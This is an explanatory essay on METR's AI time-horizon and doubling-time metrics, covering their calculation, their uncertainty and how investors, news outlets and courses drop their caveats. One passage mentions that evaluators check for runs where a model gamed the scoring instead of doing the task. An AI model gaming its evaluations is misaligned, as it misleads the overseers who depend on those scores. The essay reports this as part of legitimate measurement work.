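# How AI Capability Metrics from Safety Research Are Used by Markets and Policymakers

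## Safety evaluation figures and the people who use them

METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. To help people see danger coming, it keeps a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that charts the exponential growth in the length of software tasks AI models can complete. Sequoia Capital's *2026*, the venture capital firm's essay for company founders, cites METR for a doubling about every seven months and extends the trend to predict that AI will complete a century of expert work by 2037. The essay uses this trend to advise founders on what to build, telling them that "the ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one".

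Capability metrics summarise how well an AI model performs some class of tasks. Safety researchers produce many of them, but investors, AI companies, journalists and legislators now use them too, often for decisions the researchers did not have in mind.

### What safety evaluation is for

Safety evaluators test AI models to judge what harm the models could do, either by helping malicious users or by acting against their developers' wishes. A model's capabilities limit the harm it can do. For example, if a model can break into a company network, its developer may need to restrict access, monitor use more closely or delay release, but a model that lacks this ability needs no special safeguards against helping attackers break in.

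METR prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capability, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen METR's confidential evidence, judged that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Although the threshold was created for safety planning, Anthropic also reported on it to investors, stating in its filing for a sale of shares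 only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR is one of several evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology and advises officials on what it finds. Epoch AI, a research group, collects test results and tracks trends across the field. AI companies also have their own teams, which test models before release and publish part of what they learn.

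These bodies depend on one another. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free computing credits from them, and the UK institute is among its funders. It also needs the companies' permission to see internal information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators deep access but kept the right to redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to tell readers this and could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot trace how it reached them.

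Test results have long had a mixed audience. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), the users of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) include the engineers who build models, the firms that choose between them, the regulators who judge whether they are ready, and the journalists who report on progress. Investors are not on that list, but *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks inform investment cycles. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that benchmarks will also have legal force under the EU's AI Act, where they will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

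### The figures in circulation

Five kinds of figure turn up most often outside the research that produced them:

- A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which evaluators predict that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.
- A doubling time is the number of months in which the time horizon of the best models doubles, estimated by fitting a trend across models.
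- A success rate on a cyber or biology test is the share of attempts in which a model does what the test asks, such as breaking into a simulated network or finding the error in a laboratory protocol.
- A composite index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, so that readers can compare models that took different tests.
- "Months behind the frontier" is the time that a trailing group of models, often those that anyone can download, took to reach a score after the best models had reached it.

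The time horizon measures task difficulty, but it can easily be misread as how long an AI agent (a model with tools, working through a task in many steps) can run unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

A success rate closely reflects what happened in a test. The other figures are less direct, because someone has fitted a curve, merged several scores or subtracted one date from another. In *What's New with Numbers?*, a review of research on quantification, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) borrow the phrase "measures of measures" for indices, ratings and rankings. They observe that such numbers often circulate far from where they were produced and seem precise whether or not they are. For example, a group of models can be a few months behind on one test and a year behind on another, so a "months behind" figure means little without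 the name of the test, which headlines tend to omit.

### Hours as a common unit

The sociology of quantification studies how people make numbers and how those numbers affect the people who use them. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) gave the field one of its central terms, commensuration, which they define as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". They also analyse it as a form of power, which makes sense because whoever chooses the metric decides which differences count.

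METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. It pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. This puts very different kinds of work, such as finding a security flaw, training a small machine-learning model and repairing a broken program, on the same scale. One curve can then cover models released since 2019, whereas on any single fixed test the early models would score close to zero and the late ones close to full marks. People who have never written a program also have some idea of what a two-hour job is.

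A model may reliably complete one task and reliably fail another that takes a human just as long. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR looked at its record on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So "50% at two hours" mostly describes a mixture of tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot, and these can't be told apart by how long they take a human.

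Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans roughly 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

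The hours are also sometimes estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. The strongest models now score in that range. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) raised the problem in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

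These hours also do not add up like hours on a timesheet. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault. Sequoia's description of a century of work includes mining every customer support ticket ever filed, which by METR's definition is probably a short task repeated many times.

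### How measurement changes behaviour

The problems so far concern how people interpret the figure. Others arise when the people whose work it describes start to care about it, and social scientists have several terms for the effects.

Reactivity occurs when people change their behaviour because they are being measured. For example, some law schools alter their admissions to climb a ranking. Similarly, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, according to an estimate cited by Eriksson and colleagues.

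Performativity occurs when a model or figure changes the world it describes, sometimes making the world match it. The idea owes much to studies of finance. Mennicken and Espeland recount how sociologists traced the way pricing models became more or less true as traders used them.

Goodhart's law, named after economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Branford and Kraft cite Meta's 2025 Llama 4 models as an example. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

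Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, states that the more weight people give an indicator in social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more that pressure distorts the process the indicator is meant to monitor. A school that drills pupils for an examination, for example, may end up with worse teaching as well as scores that are a poor measure of learning.

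A developer could train its models on tasks that closely resemble METR's, which would make their time horizon rise faster than their general ability. Investors who trust the doubling time could also keep the trend going by paying for larger training runs. Both would push the line on the chart upwards, so nobody could tell them apart from the chart alone.

### Reuse and misuse

Repurposing a figure means using it for a decision other than the one it was made to inform. Investors, for example, are welcome to use METR's figures, since METR says it publishes so that "the public, governments, and companies can make informed decisions". Reuse is legitimate when the conditions that gave the figure its meaning also hold in the new setting. Otherwise it is a misuse, even if the user is honest.

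Specialists in testing use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Branford and Kraft point out that this depends on what the test is used for. A software engineer may test mathematical ability to learn whether a model will be accurate in a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may test it to compare the model with human thought, and the same test may not suit both. They also report a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or had no definition, and nearly half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured that ability. Anyone who uses a score from such a benchmark has to work out for themselves the conditions under which it holds.

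METR's time horizon figures are unusually well documented, so it is possible to check how well they fit a particular decision. For a software company deciding which jobs to hand to an AI agent, the time horizon is a reasonable first guide if the jobs resemble METR's tasks, meaning that they are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically checked. The company would probably want the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, or something stricter, since few businesses can accept an agent that fails half the time. It would also need to convert the hours. METR compares its tasks to work by a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge, so a job that takes the company's own staff one hour may correspond to a considerably longer task on METR's scale.

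The same number is a poor forecast of employment. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, because experienced staff know far more about their work than its test-takers did, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its researchers also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when they scored the work as a whole rather than by automatic checks. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a benchmark can show how often a system gives the right answer, but that studies of the technology in use are needed to show how productivity gains will change different kinds of employment.

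The chart is also too incomplete for buyers to use as a ranking of products. METR tends to prioritize evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a full record of the most capable models. At one point in 2026, the chart had no entry for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Specialists can also leave out the conditions attached to a figure. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, describes them as the longest task a model can complete, without mentioning the success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon fails many tasks of about that length and may complete some that are much longer, so a reader who relies on this description may not think to ask how much failure the intended use can tolerate.

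Whether a figure is reliable enough for a new use may depend on which part of it the user needs. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The results are therefore more reliable for judging how fast the best models are improving on METR's kind of task than for judging what a given model can do today. However, METR may have assigned its stronger test-takers to the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

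## How a time horizon and its doubling time are calculated

METR calculates the time horizon and the doubling time in separate stages, so one can be reliable when the other is not. It first fits a curve to each model's results to find that model's time horizon. It then plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line through them to find the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, and METR has since changed the tasks much more than the mathematics.

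### Tasks, people and runs

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person 30 seconds or less. METR wrote these so that it could also measure models from before 2023. Another 97 tasks take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, a person needs about nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

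METR collected more than 800 timed attempts at these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January 2026 METR note on the limitations of time horizons, Thomas Kwa estimated that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. Where METR has no usable human time, an expert or researcher estimates it. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen put the share of tasks with estimated times at 29% in the enlarged suite of 228.

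Each model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original paper and six according to METR's web page. The model works inside software that gives it tools. METR first adjusts this software on a small, separate set of tasks. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and decide whether to change the result.

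### The success curve

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, x is zero and the formula gives a success probability of one half. Halving t adds β to x, and doubling t subtracts β. METR picks the h and β that make the model's record of passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that many variants of one problem can't dominate the result.

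The 80% horizon is the value of t at which P equals 0.8. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so x has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than h. Since 2^2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. For any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

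A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 therefore has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Its predicted success at other lengths is as follows:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Although its time horizon is two hours, this model would fail about one in seven 15-minute tasks and complete nearly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

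To repeat the calculation, a reader needs to know which logarithm a published slope uses. This curve has a slope of 0.6 in base-2 logarithms and about 0.87 in natural logarithms. METR's formula for the 80% horizon uses natural logarithms, so entering 0.6 would give an 80% horizon that is a tenth of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also varies. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) equates this gap to about two doublings, so if AI can do a task half the time now, it should be able to do it 80% of the time 14 months later. But by March 2026 the best model on the chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. A company that divided the 50% horizon by five to be cautious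 would have overestimated this model's 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

METR chose the logistic curve largely for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, points out that the curve does not describe how a model's reasoning fails. On those problems, a differently shaped curve ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

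The choice matters more for models that can do nearly everything in the suite. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry altered the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve less steep, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

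Kwa warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because one pair of parameters determines the whole curve. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks. He would not use the method for 99% reliability. Measuring that would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### The trend line

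For the doubling time, METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1 / b. The models at the two ends of the line give a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is 3,300 times as long, or nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years, so about one every six months. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days using all the frontier models. Their figure is longer partly because o3 lies well above the line.

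They also recalculated the trend 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days. The trend in 80% horizons was almost the same, with a doubling time of 204 days.

A time horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. A seven-month doubling time gives growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 10 times. Over three years, the horizon grows by a factor of about 35 at the slower rate and about 1,000 at the faster one.

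### METR's successive estimates

| Release | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026), models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

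The paper's first version, in March 2025, reported a doubling time of 212 days, and a revision that added o3 lowered it to 207. Both round to the well-known figure of seven months.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. With the new suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from about two and a quarter hours to just over three and a half, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

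The same release supports an annual growth factor anywhere from 3.6 to 17, depending on the starting date. A recent start can be justified, since progress may have sped up, but a quoted doubling time means little unless the reader knows which years it covers.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The fit had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too gentle. This inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, through the same mechanism as in Barry's test. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

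Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in their update of 20 November 2026. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

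The update also covered work that needs judgment, where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. None was good enough for METR to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The suite has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress only on work that a program can check, and nobody has a comparable figure for the rest.

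### How wide the intervals are

In the January 2026 note, Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11.2 times the bottom, or about 3.5 doublings. The uncertainty about this one model therefore equals about two years of progress by the whole field at seven months per doubling, or about one year at 3.6 months per doubling.

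Kwa says he does not know whether the true value is closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the choice of tasks tends to raise or lower all their results together. But he sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, a difference that might matter for a product launch.

Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger task suite, narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, a span of about two doublings. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a wider interval for the next model, Opus 4.6, of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which takes 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%,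 and METR later marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Because the suite has so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry thinks the good scores are legitimate and takes the drop as a sign of how noisy the measure is.

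These intervals also leave out errors in the human times. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks METR lists as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose recorded times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. He roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but he cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%.

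### Why the slope is sturdier

Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any particular model's time horizon because much of the error in the horizons is shared across models. For example, suppose METR had happened to choose tasks that are unusually hard for AI, so that every model's horizon came out at half its proper value. On a logarithmic scale, every point and the line through them would be one doubling too low, but the line's slope would be the same.

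A long record also makes the doubling time less sensitive to an error in any one model's estimate. If the estimate for the last model is wrong by a factor of two, a trend of 12 doublings becomes one of 11 or 13, and a doubling time calculated from the first and last models changes by less than 10%. Kwa makes the same point about the early models, saying that it hardly affects the result whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

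Independent reanalyses support this. ErnestScribbler tried different treatments of human times, which shifted the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian replaced METR's statistical model with one that better predicted results on unseen tasks. The new model changed some horizons substantially, mostly those between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. It made almost no difference for the strongest AI models.

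Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that is not measured in hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of hours. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth. The method does not use release dates to fit the horizons, so it could not have created the trend.

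Some errors would change the slope, however, because they affect long tasks differently from short ones. METR's stronger experts may have done the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, recent models' horizons are too low, and real growth has been faster than the chart shows. An error in the other direction is just as possible. The times for most of the long tasks are estimates, and a consistent error in them could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

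These errors have a larger effect on rates measured over short periods. At 131 days per doubling, one year contains fewer than three doublings, so a factor-of-two error in the last model's time horizon would change the rate by about a third. The change from 165 to 131 days, which came mostly from revising the tasks, is similar in size. The long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months is robust. The faster recent rates probably reflect a real acceleration, since they appear in both versions of the task suite and again in the November update, but their exact values are much less certain.

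### Other kinds of work

METR has applied the same method outside software. Kwa reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software. He reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. A model with a five-hour horizon on software would therefore have a horizon of three to eight minutes on these tasks. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

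METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The measure hardly works in some domains, because a time horizon has no clear meaning if the time a task takes people does not predict whether models succeed at it. When METR tested models on understanding videos, human task time was a poor predictor of model success. OpenAI had a similar result with freelance software jobs, where a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with model success.

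Even within software, the doubling time depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the difference comes from the benchmark's time estimates, which are for an engineer who already knows the code and may understate how long the easier problems would take an outsider.

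The measured length of a task depends on who is timed. When METR timed people on repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

Models do worse on messier tasks but do not seem to improve more slowly on them. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness and found similar rates of improvement on the messier and tidier halves. This is some evidence that time horizons grow at a similar rate on more realistic work, even where the horizons themselves differ, although even the messier half contained only tasks that a program could score.

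### Extending the line

Kwa and colleagues extended the original trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A model with a 40-hour horizon is about two doublings short of 167 hours. Those doublings would take a little over 14 months at the old rate and about seven months at the new one.

Forecasts from the trend have recently been too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. This was already above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is at the top of her range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

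Longer forecasts depend on assumptions that there is not yet enough data to test. Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's well-known model of AI timelines, changing how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. It is also unclear what a horizon of several years would mean. People who work on a project for three years talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but none of the tasks behind Kwa's analysis involved interacting with people.

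### Seven caveats

Anyone can check a document that quotes a time horizon or a doubling time against seven conditions.

1. The time is a human's. It measures how hard a task is, and an AI agent that succeeds usually takes much less time.
2. The success rate is 50% unless the document gives another. Work that needs reliability calls for a much shorter horizon.
3. The tasks are mostly software, with some machine learning and cybersecurity. A claim about office work or the whole economy needs other evidence.
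4. The tasks are self-contained, and a program scores them. Most jobs include work that nobody can specify or check in this way.
5. The people METR timed had little context. Staff who know the project would often be several times faster.
6. Estimates for single models are wide and rest on few long tasks. A horizon without its interval looks far more precise than it is, and small differences between models mean almost nothing.
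7. Any date read off the extended line depends on the trend continuing. The document should state which doubling time it uses and which years that figure covers.

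## How caveats drop out as a figure is repeated

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa told MIT Technology Review that he expected the hype around METR's chart to strip out the caveats whatever METR did. Grace Huckins, who wrote the article, called the chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". By then people had been repeating METR's figures for almost a year, and they had kept some of the seven caveats much more often than others. They often still make clear that the hours are human hours, but they rarely mention that the tasks are self-contained or that the people METR timed had little context.

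### From the paper to the chart

In the paper, Kwa and colleagues give all seven caveats. They state the success rate in the abstract and begin their forecast there with "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks". Later they caution that a time horizon always depends on the domain, the choice of tasks, and the skill and context of the people timed. The first version, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), covered the same software tasks under a less careful title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They added the word "Software" to the title for the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

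Some caveats were already weaker in METR's March 2025 blog post announcing the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The opening summary mentions software but leaves out the 50% success rate. It also drops the "if", predicting that "in under five years, we will see" agents complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Further down, METR gives the success rate and warns that the best models "can only reliably complete tasks of up to a few minutes long". The conclusion leaves out software, saying that if the trend lasts to the end of the decade, AI systems will be "capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects". The post never explains that programs score the tasks, and it mentions context only in a footnote about another benchmark.

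West, one of the paper's lead authors, posted the same summary on a discussion forum with "in under a decade" in place of "in under five years" (West, 2025). The longer period comes from a figure caption in the paper, which allows for measurements being wrong by a factor of ten. The forum post did not include this explanation.

The same caption explains that the times are how long the tasks take humans, that the success rate is 50%, and that the shaded band shows a confidence interval, but anyone who copies only the image leaves this explanation behind. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, describe the version that spread online in spring 2025, which showed example tasks beside the times, such as "count words in passage" at two minutes and "find fact on web" at 11 minutes. These labels help people who have never programmed, but they make a chart of mostly software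 work look like a chart of thinking in general.

### Posts, news stories and a quiz

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Davis, a computer scientist, criticize the chart but praise the paper as mostly responsible. They blame METR's blog and social media posts for dropping the paper's qualifications, and other users for amplifying the result. One user predicted that within a year "AI will do a reasonable job on most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks", although the caveat was that METR had measured tidy tasks. Marcus and Davis saw no posts that mentioned that a trend in software might not extend to other kinds of thinking, but they do not report how many posts they read. Their charge against the blog is too strong, since METR did give the success rate and discuss possible errors there.

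In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to its graph, and the posts became panicked. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's own post specified 50% success, but people left that out when they repeated the figure. Marcus left out a caveat too. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph, Marcus dismissed the concern because a higher required success rate would leave plenty of room for improvement. But METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and switching to the 80% horizon does little to avoid this problem because METR calculates it from the same fitted curve.

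News stories kept more of the caveats than posts did, although their headlines had little room for them. Lovely (2025) reported the original result in *Nature* under the headline *AI could soon tackle projects that take humans weeks*, with the caveat beneath it that "some researchers are wary of long-term predictions". The story kept the 50% rate, but its passage on month-long tasks did not mention software and gave starting a company and making scientific discoveries as examples of what an expert can do in a month. Kwa and colleagues had taken those examples from the researcher Richard Ngo's description of a much more general AI. They added a footnote to the later version of the paper explaining that their own forecast covers only software tasks.

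A New York Times reporter spent an afternoon at METR's office in April 2026. In his story, which The Star reprinted as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), he explained that METR tests only programming and AI research and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can replace. But he described the horizon as the length of task, "in human-hours", that an agent could complete "reliably". Models fail half the time on tasks of that length, so "reliably" contradicts the caveat about the success rate.

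Writers who try to correct misreadings can make the same omission. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a popular meme. His introduction reports METR's February announcement that Anthropic's latest model "could complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours", but he doesn't give a success rate. Two weeks before he published, METR had corrected its curve fitting, which lowered the model's estimated horizon to about 12 hours.

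In teaching material, the figure becomes something to memorise. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* has a table of how long the tasks AI can complete will be if the seven-month doubling continues, from five hours in November 2025 to 1,280 hours, or eight months of work, in July 2030. Below it is a quiz question on how often this length doubles, with "Every 7 months" and "Every 3 months" among the answers. The table implies seven, but METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, so a student could reasonably have picked three. The table also gives August 2027 as the date for a 40-hour horizon. METR reported a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, though on a different set of tasks.

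| Caveat | METR's blog post | Post quoted by Marcus and Davis | Story in The Star | Projection in *AI Doubling Rate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours are human hours | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 50% success | In the body, not the summary | No | No ("reliably") | No |
| Mostly software | In the summary, not the conclusion | No | Yes | No |
| Self-contained tasks that a program scores | Barely | Reversed ("messiest") | No | No |
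| Timed people had little context | Only in a footnote on another benchmark | No | No | No |
| Wide uncertainty for single models | Partly | No | No | No |
| Forecast needs the trend to continue | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Caveats tend to be repeated along with a figure when they fit in the same sentence, as "human-hours" and "if this continues" do. The caveat about context tends to drop out because it takes a paragraph to explain what context is and why a newcomer to a project needs several times as long as its maintainer.

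Globaia, a website that presents the trend to the general public, gives a short but fairly careful account. It defines the horizon by how long a task takes a skilled human, gives the 50% success rate, and reports a frontier of about 17 hours along with METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours. But it introduces the figure as a measure of "work" and does not mention software in that passage.

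### What happened in health news

Nobody has counted these losses across a proper sample of retellings of METR's chart. Petroc Sumner and colleagues made such a count for health research claims in a 2014 BMJ study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories that covered the research.

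The researchers checked whether a release or story went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger claim about cause and effect, or applying a result from animals to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that did so when the release had | News stories that did so when the release had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
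| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

The study is correlational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same studies because those studies are easy to overstate, or scientists may overstate their results to both. This is one reason the group later ran a randomised trial of press-release wording. The study also measures exaggeration against each paper, so it misses any exaggeration in the paper itself.

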